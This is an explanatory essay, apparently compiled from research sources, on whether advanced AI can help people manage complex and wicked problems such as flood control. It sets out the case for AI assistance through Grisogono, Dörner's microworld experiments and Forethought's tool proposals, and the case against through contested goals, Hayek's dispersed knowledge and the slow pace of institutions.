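# Using advanced AI to help people manage complex problems: the case for it and the risks

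## Complex problems and the idea of machine help

Since about 1960, researchers have proposed that computers should help people manage problems with more interacting parts than anyone can keep in mind at once. The usual examples are climate change, epidemics, supply chains and most questions of public policy. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human perception, reasoning or judgment, has broadened the kinds of help proposed. AI systems can interpret satellite images, improve forecasts and draft plans, and some can carry out the plans. The help comes at three stages: sensing (finding out what is happening), processing (working out what it means and what will happen next) and planning (choosing what to do).

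### Flood management as an example

All three stages can be seen in a river basin, the area of land that drains into one river. In the sensing stage, river gauges, rain gauges, weather radar and satellites record how much rain is falling, how wet the soil already is and how high the river stands. Processing turns those readings into a forecast. One model calculates how much of the rain will run off the land and when it will reach the river, and another calculates how high the water will rise at each town. Because the models rely on an uncertain weather forecast, forecasters run them many times with slightly different inputs and look at the spread of results.

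Planning means deciding what to do about the forecast. A dam operator may release water before the storm to make room for the flood. A mayor decides which districts to evacuate and in what order. Over decades, a government decides where to build levees (embankments that keep a river in its channel) and where to forbid new houses. A decision-support system is software that gathers information, models the situation and compares options for the person who decides.

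Managing floods becomes a different problem as the area grows. In a village, one gauge and a siren may be enough, the people who decide know the people who have to leave, and the emergency lasts hours. Across a river basin, dams and levees affect one another. Releasing water from a dam raises the river below it, a levee around one town sends water to the next, and many authorities have a say. On a continent, one weather system can flood several basins in the same week, so countries compete for the same pumps and rescue crews, and any agreement on data or water has to cross borders. More computing power helps with the growing number of interacting parts, but much less with the growing number of authorities and countries that have to agree.

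### Complicated and complex problems

A complex problem is one whose parts affect one another through feedback and delay, so nobody can solve it piece by piece. The machinery that lifts a dam's gates is complicated but not complex. It has many parts, but an engineer can take it apart, find the fault and fix it. *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems*, an article on problem-solving research, defines a complicated problem as one with a solution and experts who can find it, and a complex problem as one that is new and has no known solution, and therefore no experts. This distinction is rough, since river basins pose complex problems and have plenty of expert hydrologists. Their expertise covers parts of the problem, but the difficulty lies in how the parts interact.

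Interdependence makes complex problems hard to manage. Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, observes that dividing such a problem into sub-problems creates more problems than it solves, because the partial solutions interact. For example, if each town along a river builds the levee that suits it best, the last town may flood worse than before.

Feedback means that an effect influences its own cause. A levee makes the land behind it look safe, so people build there, and the next flood to top the levee destroys more than the last one did. People then demand a higher levee. Delay is the time between an action and its result. Water takes days to travel down a long river, and the effects of clearing or replanting a forest in the hills take decades to appear. A person who acts, sees nothing happen and acts again may get the effects of both actions at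 once.

The people inside the system also adapt. Farmers, developers and insurers respond to each new rule, sometimes by finding a way round it, so a measure that worked ten years ago may no longer work. Causes also run between scales. When thousands of households pave their gardens, the river flows faster, and a national rule on insurance changes what households do. Grisogono concludes that there is no single right scale at which to act.

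*It Requires More Than Intelligence* also lists two other features of complex problems. Important information is missing or out of reach, and several goals compete. A reservoir's operators, for example, need it empty to catch a flood but full to water farms and drive turbines.

Psychologists have used microworlds to study how people handle such problems under controlled conditions. A microworld is a computer simulation of a complex system, such as a town or a supply chain, that a test subject tries to manage. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* mentions simulated power plants, water distribution systems and firefighting crews. An early microworld called Lohhausen had more than 2,000 variables, according to *Complex Problem Solving*, and made the subject mayor of a small town for ten simulated years. A microworld can reproduce interdependence,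 feedback and delay. But the experimenter usually sets the subject's goals or the range within which certain variables must stay, and a real mayor has nobody to do that.

### Wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) is the standard account of problems in which the goal itself is in dispute. Rittel and Webber, Berkeley professors of design and city planning respectively, wanted to explain why Americans had turned against planners, highway engineers and other professionals just as those professions were becoming good at their jobs. They argued that the professions had dealt with the relatively easy problems, such as sewers, clean water and paved streets, and had then applied the methods of science and engineering to problems of a different kind.

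Rittel and Webber called the easier kind of problem tame. A chess player who has to give checkmate in five moves knows what the task is and when it is finished. They called nearly all public policy issues, from the route of a freeway to the rate of a tax, wicked, meaning tricky or vicious, not malicious. A wicked problem is a complex problem in which people also disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. Five of the ten properties they list matter most for machine help.

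A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, which Rittel and Webber illustrate with poverty. If poverty means low income, the cause may be a weak economy or a lack of skills. If it is a lack of skills, the problem extends to the schools. The cause may equally be poor health. Identifying a cause also determines the remedy. With floods, for example, an engineer who sees too much water asks for a dam, a planner who sees houses in the wrong place asks for zoning, and a social worker who sees families with nowhere else to live asks for cheaper homes on higher ground. Each needs different data, so nobody can collect "all the information" before choosing an approach.

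Such a problem also has no stopping rule. Someone solving an equation can tell when they have finished, but planners stop because they have run out of money, time or patience. Rittel and Webber write that social problems are at best "re-solved—over and over again".

Answers to a complex problem are better or worse, never true or false. A hydrologist can be wrong about the height of tomorrow's flood, but farmers and city residents will judge a decision to flood farmland to spare the city differently without either side having made a mistake.

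A solution also can never be tested conclusively, because its consequences keep spreading through other systems, and a later one may outweigh all the earlier benefits. Finally, planners cannot learn by trial and error as a chess player can, because their attempts cannot be undone. Nobody can build a dam, resettle a valley's residents, and then restore the valley after seeing the result.

The category is very wide, and a wicked problem can contain tame parts. In flood planning, for example, a forecast of the river's height at noon tomorrow can be checked against a gauge. Machine help is easiest to build and check for parts like this. However, Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely, and software makes that easy to do. A program that ranks flood plans by the value of the property they protect gives rich districts priority over poor ones without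 any debate.

Their essay also describes an ideal much like present hopes for AI, in which governance is a continuous process of searching out goals, forecasting changes, simulating alternative actions, monitoring the results and correcting errors. They judged this ideal unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable. The barriers they named included insufficient human intelligence, inadequate theory and the diversity of people's aims. AI might lower the first two barriers, but whether it can do anything about the third is a separate question.

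### The law of requisite variety

A result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, makes the case for more capable managers precise. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagines a table in which each row is a disturbance that threatens to upset a system, and each column is a response open to the regulator, the person or device that tries to keep the system steady. Each cell holds the outcome of one response to one disturbance. "Variety" is the number of different disturbances, responses or outcomes.

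Suppose flood waves come in twelve sizes, numbered 1 to 12, and a dam operator can respond to each wave by holding back nothing, cutting it by one size or cutting it by two. Under any one response, waves of different sizes still reach the town at different sizes. The operator wants the town to face as few flood sizes as possible.

| Size of wave at the dam | Cut made by the operator | Size on arrival at the town |
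|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2 | 7 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0, 1, 2 | 10 |

Four kinds of flood remain, and no strategy can leave fewer. The operator has three responses, and each produces a different outcome for every wave, so at most three waves can share an outcome. Twelve waves therefore need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* outcomes, a limit Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

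Four kinds of flood is the minimum, and a regulator might not get that low. If each response led to a separate set of outcomes, switching between responses wouldn't help, and the town would still face twelve kinds of flood. The minimum drops when the surroundings absorb some of the disturbance. If meadows above the town flatten the waves so that, under any one response, they arrive in six kinds with two waves to each, the minimum falls from four to two. For this reason, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, gets by in a varied environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

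Responses are of no use to a regulator that cannot tell disturbances apart, so Ashby also treats regulation as a matter of communication. In his example, a railway signalman in fog has all his levers but does not know where the trains are. Timing matters too, since a thermostat reacts only once the water has begun to cool, while a mouse that sees the cat coming can reach its hole first. A flood forecast likewise lets a dam operator act before the water arrives. AI can therefore help a regulator distinguish more situations, recognize them earlier and find combinations of gate settings that nobody had tried. It does not add a reservoir or give the operator authority over the next dam downstream.

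The law also doesn't specify which outcomes people want. Ashby said explicitly that something outside the theory has to settle this before regulation can begin. His examples were a cat, which must keep dry, and a fish, which must keep wet. In the flood example, the arithmetic is the same whether the operator protects the town or the farms. The law applies to complex problems in general, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over outcomes that makes some of them wicked.

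### Computers as an extension of thinking

The idea that computers might supply some of the missing capacity took shape when a program's user might wait days for a result. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described recording his own working hours in 1957 and finding that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had drawn them. Once, he spent several hours putting six experiments on a common scale and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one proves little, but it led him to propose a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines would retrieve, calculate, simulate and plot. He wanted machines to help while people were still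 formulating a problem, and quickly enough to be useful as events unfolded.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) wrote that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or economic output, and that the problems were also becoming more urgent. He proposed augmenting human intellect, by which he meant increasing a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions. He imagined an architect using a screen to try out a building on a hillside. The architect's computer "clerk" works out, for example, that one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings.

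Engelbart listed four means by which people extend their abilities: artifacts (including the machine), language, methods and training. He expected progress to come from improving them together, and he doubted that a person's effectiveness was "intelligence limited" at all. Both men described equipment that did not yet exist, so their papers propose a programme but contain no evidence that it works.

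### Augmentation, synergy and delegation

Engelbart's word "augmentation" is still in use. It means using AI to help people manage a problem better than they could unaided, with people still making the decisions. For example, a dam operator might make better releases with a forecasting system than without one. Synergy is a stricter standard, which requires people and AI together to do better than either would alone. If the forecasting system would have made better releases by itself than the operator made with its help, there is augmentation but no synergy. Delegation means letting an AI system decide and act without a person approving each decision, as when software opens the dam's gates by itself.

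Licklider touched on all three. He expected a partnership between people and computers to outdo a person alone, and hoped it would think in ways that neither brains nor existing machines could. He also conceded that machines alone would probably dominate in the end, but wrote that it might take ten years or five hundred to reach that point.

People who write about AI and complex problems disagree about what role AI should have. Some hold that human attention and memory are now the main limit and that AI can extend them. Grisogono, for example, proposes an AI system that would build and test a model of the problem in dialogue with the person who decides. Others reply that societies often know what to do but lack the agreement, authority or will to do it. A third group accepts that AI may help but warns that people who rely on it may lose the skill to work without it, and with that skill their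 oversight, the ability to understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does. A fourth group disagrees with all of these views and argues that people should delegate more, because human decision-makers are slow and biased and their approval may add little. Much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact. Do better forecasts lead to better action, given that accurate flood warnings have sometimes gone unused? Can AI manage systems with long delays, or help people who disagree about goals? Do people and AI together outperform either alone? Can people who rely on AI still check it, and do AI systems with wide access stay within their instructions?

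## The case that AI can make up for human limits

Many proposals to use AI on complex problems start from the claim that these problems have become too complex for human minds to manage. Grisogono, a researcher at Flinders University in Australia, develops this claim in detail. She argues that past successes have made the world more complex than people can handle unaided, and that training improves people only so far, so machines should supply the abilities people lack. Her evidence about human performance comes mainly from German experiments in which many people ruined the simulated worlds they had to manage.

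### How success made problems harder

Grisogono starts from evolution and defines intelligence as the ability to find effective responses to problems that random trial and error is unlikely to solve. When one species gets better at this, it sets harder problems for the species around it. A predator that learns to hunt in packs, for example, forces its prey to keep better watch, which forces the predator to hunt more cleverly still. Cooperation helps, but the members of a group then have to maintain their relationships and catch cheats. Intelligence and complexity therefore ratchet each other up. The process levels off when evolution can't improve sensing and processing any further, or when the pressure to improve weakens.

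She argues that human inventiveness has raised living standards and lengthened lives, but that the same changes have kept adding to a network of interdependent problems that neither national governments nor international bodies manage well. In her military example, armies field tougher vehicles and better mine detectors, and their opponents respond with mines that are deadlier and harder to find.

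The German psychologist Dörner raised the same worry decades earlier. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and Acting under Uncertainty and Complexity", 1983), he observed that a century before, only philosophers of religion would have cared about disputes between schools of Islam in Persia. By 1983, those disputes were affecting property deals in a town outside Frankfurt.

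Grisogono claims that complexity has passed a human limit, but she offers no measure of complexity, so this is a judgement rather than a finding. She reads Rittel and Webber's inability to prescribe a cure for wicked problems as a sign that human cleverness could no longer overcome human limits, but they also blamed the diversity of people's aims.

She is more specific about which human limits matter. Working memory and attention can hold only a few of a problem's parts at a time. It is even harder to predict how those parts will change when effects are out of proportion to their causes. People also have to keep learning as a situation changes, at a scale and speed they cannot sustain, and stress and fatigue make them worse at it. Finally, they rely on mental shortcuts that served ancestors who had to keep track of about a hundred individuals.

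### Dörner's simulated worlds

Dörner and his colleagues built microworlds to study how people cope with such demands. He explained that politicians are hard to study directly because they do not like researchers to observe them and their biographies have gaps. He added, with some humour, that people who write letters to newspapers are usually sure they could govern better, so his group let them try.

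*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes one of these microworlds, Moro, in detail. The subject plays an aid worker helping the Moros, about 500 semi-nomads who live on millet and cattle at the southern edge of the Sahel, the dry belt below the Sahara. The subject has 20 simulated years, a loan and a vague instruction to improve the Moros' living conditions. The simulation contains 65 variables, including groundwater, pasture and the number of tsetse flies, and subjects can ask about 45 of them. They can take 25 kinds of action, such as drilling wells, opening a field hospital or buying fertilizer, but they aren't shown the list and have to think of the measures themselves.

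One team immediately tackled two complaints in its instructions, too little water and too many tsetse flies. It drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. This worked at first, and the herd grew. But the larger herd ate so much grass that the pasture could not recover. Heavy use of wells can also ruin the Moros by lowering the groundwater. Both disasters develop slowly, so a growing herd can hide them for years.

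According to Grisogono, most subjects scored some quick wins, then had to deal with the side effects, and then with the side effects of their remedies, until about 90 per cent had driven their worlds into collapse or chronic failure. Dörner's own accounts are less exact. In his 1983 lecture, he reported that some subjects did rather well and others worse, and he compared the best with the worst because the contrast was easier to see. Dörner and Güss watched 75 managers and about 650 students play one or more of three microworlds, but they state that they did not study how often each error occurred. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a sympathetic reader's rough summary rather than a measured failure rate.

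In Dörner's Lohhausen experiment, each subject acted as mayor of a small town. The instructions mixed large problems with small ones, including high youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. The better mayors worked out what they wanted to achieve and then kept to a fairly steady course. The poorer ones took up whichever complaint was most conspicuous and dropped it when a more conspicuous one appeared.

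As the game went on, the better mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions, and they often repeated an answer in their own words. They made more decisions and backed up each main measure with supporting ones. They also stopped more often to examine their own thinking. Some of the less successful subjects in Dörner's experiments became aggressive or withdrew. A few threatened to execute workers for sabotage when a factory's output fell, while others developed headaches or forgot their appointments.

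According to Grisogono, the most important difference was that successful subjects could tolerate ambiguity. They built a picture of the causes, treated surprises as something to learn from and kept questioning their own views. The others tended to settle early on one explanation and defend it against the evidence.

Dörner and Güss sort the mistakes they saw into 24 types. Some involve failing to plan ahead, as when players of a firefighting game did not move their trucks because nothing was burning yet. Others involve failing to check results. One Moro team spent a lot of money on nutrition specialists to change the Moros' diet, but never checked whether it had worked. The Moros were in fact eating less beef, so the team could have sold more cattle. People were also too cautious at times, and some groups with three hours to play spent half of that time gathering information before making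 any decisions.

### The needs for certainty and competence

Ignorance does not fully explain these failures. Grisogono reports that when an audience sees the successful and unsuccessful habits listed side by side, everyone can tell which list leads to success. Yet she writes that 90 per cent of the same people, if put in charge of a microworld, will show the habits they have just identified as bad.

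Dörner and his colleagues explain this by two needs, for certainty and for competence, which they picture as tanks. Correct predictions fill the certainty tank and surprises drain it. Effective actions fill the competence tank and failures drain it. While both tanks are reasonably full, people explore, reflect and take risks when they have to. When the levels fall too low, people become anxious, look for reassurance and dismiss bad news. That makes them more likely to fail again, which drains the tanks further.

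Success can sustain itself in the same way, but less reliably. Good results refill the tanks, but a sound decision can still turn out badly in a complex system, so even the most capable player will sometimes run low. Grisogono uses this difference to explain why failure was so much more common than success.

The 2022 paper adds a third tank for affiliation, the need to belong, and traces nearly all the errors to people's wish to protect their feeling of competence. For instance, one team devised a formula for its decisions, felt in control and saw no need to think further. This explanation is plausible, but Dörner and Güss inferred the motives from watching people play and did not measure anyone's need for competence. They present the work as a starting point for testing.

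### From microworlds to real decisions

Dörner and Güss chose microworlds because they avoid a weakness in studies of real disasters. An investigator who works backwards from a known catastrophe tends to find errors that nobody could have recognized at the time. In a microworld, the experimenter sees the decisions before anyone knows the outcome.

The drawback is a loss of realism. Moro takes about ten minutes to learn and one or two hours to play, and its subjects have no experienced staff to consult. When they proposed something that the program did not cover, such as developing tourism or asking the United Nations for money, the experimenter found a plausible reason to refuse. A real aid worker could have tried both. Dörner conceded in 1983 that he had observed people in games, but thought the resemblance to real behaviour too strong to ignore. Such a resemblance justifies more research,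 but it does not establish that a person who fails in Moro would fail in office.

Later research has not settled the matter. Psychologists worked hard on scoring performance reliably and comparing the scores with other tests. In *Complex Problem Solving*, Dörner and the psychologist Joachim Funke objected that this work had neglected the question of whether the tasks still contained what makes real problems complex. Their article appears in the collection *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach*, edited by Schoppek, Funke and colleagues (2018). *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, from the same collection, also calls for microworlds that are closer to real life. It found that reasoning ability and prior knowledge both helped predict how well people did.

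That result affects what kind of AI would help people most. Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor educational background explained why some subjects did better than others. If he was right, AI that coaches people out of bad habits should help more than AI that only calculates. If reasoning and knowledge do matter, AI that supplies them should help too. But in that case, experienced officials may also do better in their own field than students who are new to the Moros, which would mean the experiments exaggerate how badly real decision-makers perform.

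Some subjects also succeeded without a machine's help. Dörner (1990) shows the results of one who kept the Moros in good conditions over a long period, so Moro is hard, but an unaided person can manage it. To conclude that people cannot manage real problems unaided, Grisogono has to assume that climate change or an epidemic is far harder than a simulation with 65 variables. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it does not show that a machine would help, and Dörner's experiments did not test this.

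If good habits bring success, teaching them might be cheaper than building machines. Dörner's group tested such teaching in an experiment described in his book *The Logic of Failure* (excerpted on the blog Isegoria), which compared a control group with two groups that received instruction. One of the instructed groups learned about feedback, critical variables, setting goals and changing priorities. The instruction had no impressive effect. Grisogono, drawing on later studies, is somewhat more hopeful. She writes that people can learn better habits, but only with a lot of practice and continuing support. She believes that even trained people reach a limit in their competence and in how much complexity they can manage, though she does not say where that limit is.

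### The system Grisogono proposes

Grisogono proposes a decision-support system that would be strong where people are weak. She does not want its designers to copy human intelligence, because they might copy its flaws too. A person would still make the decisions, partly because people can only learn to trust such a system by working with it. The system would have an interface for that person, a core that models the problem, and a connection to the outside world. In 2020 she wrote that the complete system was well beyond what was then possible.

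Suppose a mayor is thinking of raising a levee. The interface would begin with a dialogue about the goal, the area and the years to consider. It would then show a simplified model of the flood plain, along with the mayor's options, their likely consequences and the uncertainty of each. It would also list the model's assumptions, for example that nobody will build new houses behind the higher levee. The mayor could challenge that assumption, ask what would happen if it proved false, or have the system look for more data. If two goals seemed to conflict, the interface would help the mayor find out whether a different plan could serve both. It would keep a record of how each decision was reached so that others could check it later.

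The interface would also watch for the mayor's biases. If the mayor had read only studies that favoured the levee, it would point this out and suggest others. It would present several explanations of the flooding to keep the mayor from settling on the first one. It would also show that it was monitoring the warning signs and had plans ready, to counter the anxiety in Dörner's model. Such reassurance carries a risk, because the team with the formula also felt reassured.

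Behind the interface, the core would keep models at several scales, from the whole river basin down to single districts, and the links between them. It would correct these models by comparing their predictions with what happened. If it forecast a flood of 4 metres and the gauge read 4.5, the soil might have absorbed less water than predicted, or new paving upstream might have sped up the runoff. The core would keep both explanations until later storms showed whether the river rose higher than forecast only after wet weeks, which would suggest waterlogged soil, or after every storm, which would suggest paving. If the model had left out paving, the core would add it.

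For wicked problems, Grisogono wants the core to predict how residents, companies and officials will respond to a measure, and to find combinations of incentives and compensation that enough of them would accept. Modeling people would be harder than modeling rivers. The core would also model the decision-maker to learn how to communicate in ways that person values and trusts. She recognizes that similar techniques have already been used to manipulate voters and calls for a code of conduct.

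The connection to the outside world would let the system gather data, run small tests and deal with other organizations on the decision-maker's behalf. She wants this access to be almost unrestricted, which conflicts with a common safety proposal to limit what an AI system can reach.

### Which parts exist in 2026

Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, can already provide the dialogue. They can discuss a plan, list its assumptions and explain it to different readers. A language model working as an AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions with software tools towards a goal, can also search for data and run programs, which provides a basic version of the outside connection. These abilities do not give it a tested model of the river or the town under discussion.

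Models that correct themselves exist mainly for physical systems. In *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, Turner (2025) proposes an arrangement similar to Grisogono's, in which people monitor the whole planet, model it and deliberate about what to do. His working examples include the power grid, where AI helps match demand to the changing supply from wind and sun, and weather forecasting. Forecasting comes close to Grisogono's cycle of prediction and correction because forecasters regularly update their models with new observations. Turner finds that the deliberation is missing. The world has very few institutions for global governance, and he expects people's unwillingness to change to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of data.

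*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader survey of the use of AI in sustainability science, the study of how people, climate and nature affect one another. It covers 8,504 papers from 2020 to 2024 in eight areas. An AI screening tool chose about nine in ten of them from their titles and abstracts, and a language model then identified the kind of AI in 5,603 papers.

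| Kind of AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classical machine learning (older statistical methods that find patterns in data) | 2,381 | 42% |
| Deep learning for one narrow task | 2,163 | 39% |
| Newer methods, including language models | 1,059 | 19% |

These counts measure how much researchers use AI, not how well it works, because the reviewers did not assess the quality of the papers. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, paid for the workshop, travel and research assistance, and employs two of the authors.

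AI's clearest successes are in modeling the atmosphere. AI weather models are about as accurate as physics-based ones on standard tests and need far less computing once trained. ACE2, which imitates a conventional atmospheric model, runs almost a hundred times as fast. That speed would be valuable in a system like Grisogono's, because comparing many options takes many runs of the model. AI also helps gather data. Researchers have used it to extract reports of drought damage from two decades of German newspapers and to compile records of more than 22,000 disasters from Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia records were no better than existing databases.

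AI has achieved less on problems in which more parts interact. Good observations of the Earth go back only a few decades, which is too short a time for an AI system to learn how the climate changes over the long run. When researchers apply AI weather models to a warmer world, the models predict temperatures that are too low. Programs that look for tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a system such as an ice sheet changes drastically, have worked mostly on simulated data. Most programs that predict hazards still predict only a single one, though shocks such as a flood, a conflict and an outbreak of disease can strike together.

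Galaz and colleagues add that these programs address what will happen, when and where, but not why, what would happen under a different choice, or how confident to be. Grisogono's interface would have to answer the questions these programs don't address. Galaz and colleagues also write that AI is "rarely used openly" in decisions about interconnected shocks. People make these decisions in a hurry, with unreliable information and difficult moral choices, which makes it hard for them to trust an AI system.

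The authors also rated the eight areas themselves, with 15 to 23 of them scoring each one. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Conclusions and recommendations* rates research on the Earth system, fresh water, cities and science communication as relatively mature. Collective decision-making, the area closest to the models of stakeholders that Grisogono wants, scored lowest for both data and model performance. Work on the Earth system and on interconnected shocks scored low for accessibility, so local communities and charities can make little use of it. The authors caution that their scores varied widely and that nobody outside the team took part.

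### Speeding up the most useful tools

Grisogono ended her paper by asking for AI investment to shift from systems that compete with people to systems that work with them. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt go further in the more recent *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), asking which tools to build first. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk, the risk of wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects, and they want AI to help people survive it.

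They favour tools for foresight, coordination and countering specific dangers. Foresight tools would forecast new technologies or check facts. Coordination tools would help parties negotiate, or verify that a country was keeping to a treaty without exposing its secrets. But the same tools could help a small group seize power. AI might counter specific dangers by automating research on AI safety, or by screening orders for genetic material to stop anyone from assembling a pandemic virus.

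Their main argument is that a small gain in speed can matter a great deal if it changes the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Suppose that AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in 24 months and to screen for such viruses reliably in 27. Nobody may be able to delay the first date, since that could require many competing developers to agree. But if a single organization brought the second date forward by four months, the defence would be in place before the threat.

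Forethought describes several ways to gain the time. Developers can collect training data for a chosen task and build tests to measure performance on it. They can write software that helps an existing model handle the task better, even if the next model makes that software obsolete. They can also persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for useful applications. Where AI itself is not the obstacle, the work may be to improve the user interface or prepare institutions to adopt the tool. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect these efforts to gain only weeks or months on products that the market already wants, but perhaps years on neglected ones.

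On this basis, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and perhaps more than half later. Both figures are personal judgements. They argue from how AI development works and do not report a trial in which one of these tools reduced a risk.

A later series describes possible tools more concretely. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, divides them into five areas: collective epistemics (how a society works out what is true), personal decision support, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance. *Design sketches for angels on the shoulder* (January 2026) describes "guardian angels" that would warn users before they do something they could seriously regret, much as Grisogono's interface would warn of biases. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness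 describes a service that people could query like a search engine to learn how likely an event is. Its answers would be as good as those of a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record. Another tool would let people explore what a course of action might lead to.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* calls all of these "just early sketches" and says the most useful tools could look quite different. So in early 2026, bias warnings and on-demand scenarios like those Grisogono wanted in 2020 were still ideas that their supporters hoped someone would build.

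One reader of *Strategic awareness tools*, a version of the second sketch posted on the forum LessWrong, doubted that people would use such tools as intended. The reader argued that most users would passively accept the answers. The few who checked them and added knowledge would do so only in fields they knew well and when they had time, and they would need some reward. Grisogono's system depends even more on active users, because decision-makers must be willing to explain their reasoning and let the system criticize it.

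## The case that intelligence is not what is missing

Grisogono blames failures to manage complex problems largely on the limits of human minds. Critics can accept that these limits exist and still doubt that they are what holds societies back. Even if a river authority had a perfect flood forecast and unlimited computing power, residents would still disagree about whose land to flood. Only people living along the river would know many of the relevant facts, and a new levee would still take years of hearings and construction.

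### No agreed goal

Optimization software looks for the option with the highest score, so someone has to decide how to score the options. Suppose plan A prevents €50 million of flood damage in a town but costs farmers €15 million, while plan B prevents €30 million and costs the farmers nothing. If everyone's losses count equally, plan A scores higher, at €35 million to €30 million. If the farmers' losses count double, perhaps because they are poorer, plan B scores higher, at €30 million to €20 million. More computing power could improve the estimates of damage, but it could not determine how much the farmers' losses should count.

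Designers can avoid such disputes by choosing something that is easy to measure, but this causes other problems. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on AI and environmental problems, gives the example of Twitter (now X), which ranked posts by engagement. An audit she cites found that the ranking amplified emotional posts and hostility towards opposing groups, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. A more capable program would have pursued the same poor measure more effectively.

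Analysis can still narrow a dispute that it can't settle. In the flood example, plan A is better unless the farmers' losses are given more than about 1.3 times the weight of the town's. Residents who disagree about the exact weight may find that they are all on the same side of 1.3, and so favor the same plan. The argument from contested goals is therefore strongest where people's priorities differ so much that better estimates would not change anyone's choice.

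### Knowledge that nobody can gather in one place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made a different objection, directed at central economic planning. He granted that if one mind had all the relevant information, a known set of preferences and a full list of the available means, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic", but he denied that any society is in that position. He argued that experts may be able to assemble scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty and someone who knows of a machine standing idle.

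Hayek gave two reasons why a central authority can't simply collect such knowledge. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also keep changing. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day in response to facts that nobody knew the day before, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Some local knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it but would struggle to put it into words. An experienced levee inspector, for example, may notice that a bank looks wrong before they can say why.

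Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who would still need some information about the wider economy. Prices provide that information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

AI weakens part of this argument. A language model can read inspectors' notes, complaints and photographs without first reducing them to a few statistical categories, so a central office can now use information that would have been lost in 1945. But somebody still has to record the information and have a reason to report it honestly, and a landowner hoping for compensation has a reason to exaggerate. No system can collect information that people have not yet discovered.

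Hayek's argument is also much weaker against AI that helps local people decide, since he wanted them to have more information from outside. And his own remedy, prices, is missing where many complex problems arise. A town that builds a levee usually pays nothing for the water it sends downstream, so it has no price incentive to protect people there by building a lower one.

### The pace of institutions and construction

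In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that how fast AI changes the world will depend largely on people and organizations. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they are not predicting a small effect. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion, which proceed at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on the paper give language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation, which turns a method into a product. During diffusion, people adopt the products, and work and institutions slowly adjust to them.

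In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI to lag decades behind its technical ability where mistakes can do serious harm, because organizations need time to change and regulators need evidence of safety. They also warn that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, poorly predict economic effects. A model may pass an exam for engineers long before a dam authority has a product it can use, staff who know how to use it and rules on who is liable when it fails.

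Faster analysis does little to shorten a project when other stages take most of the time. Suppose a levee takes one year of analysis, five of negotiation and permits, and four of construction. If AI did the analysis a hundred times faster, the project would still take just over nine years instead of ten, unless a better plan also shortened the other stages.

The comparison with electricity is only an analogy, though, and the delay it suggests will vary. A hydrologist can start using a new forecasting program as soon as it is available, but a new rule for releasing water from a dam may need the consent of several governments. The argument also concerns the timing of AI's benefits more than their eventual size.

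### Planet-centred AI and the assumptions of machine learning

Pérez-Ortiz, a researcher at University College London, thinks current approaches to responsible AI concentrate on users and communities and neglect the larger systems in which AI operates. Her alternative, planet-centred AI, would make the health of ecosystems and the long-term course of social and natural systems explicit design aims. Her technical argument is that wicked problems violate assumptions that ordinary machine learning depends on, including those below.

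| What machine learning usually assumes | What happens in a wicked problem |
|---|---|
| Designers can fix the objective in advance | People dispute the objective and revise it |
| Conditions are stable or change slowly | Conditions can change abruptly, sometimes in response to the AI system |
| Past data resemble the future | New conditions may have no precedent |
| Mistakes made while learning are cheap or reversible | Mistakes can do lasting harm |
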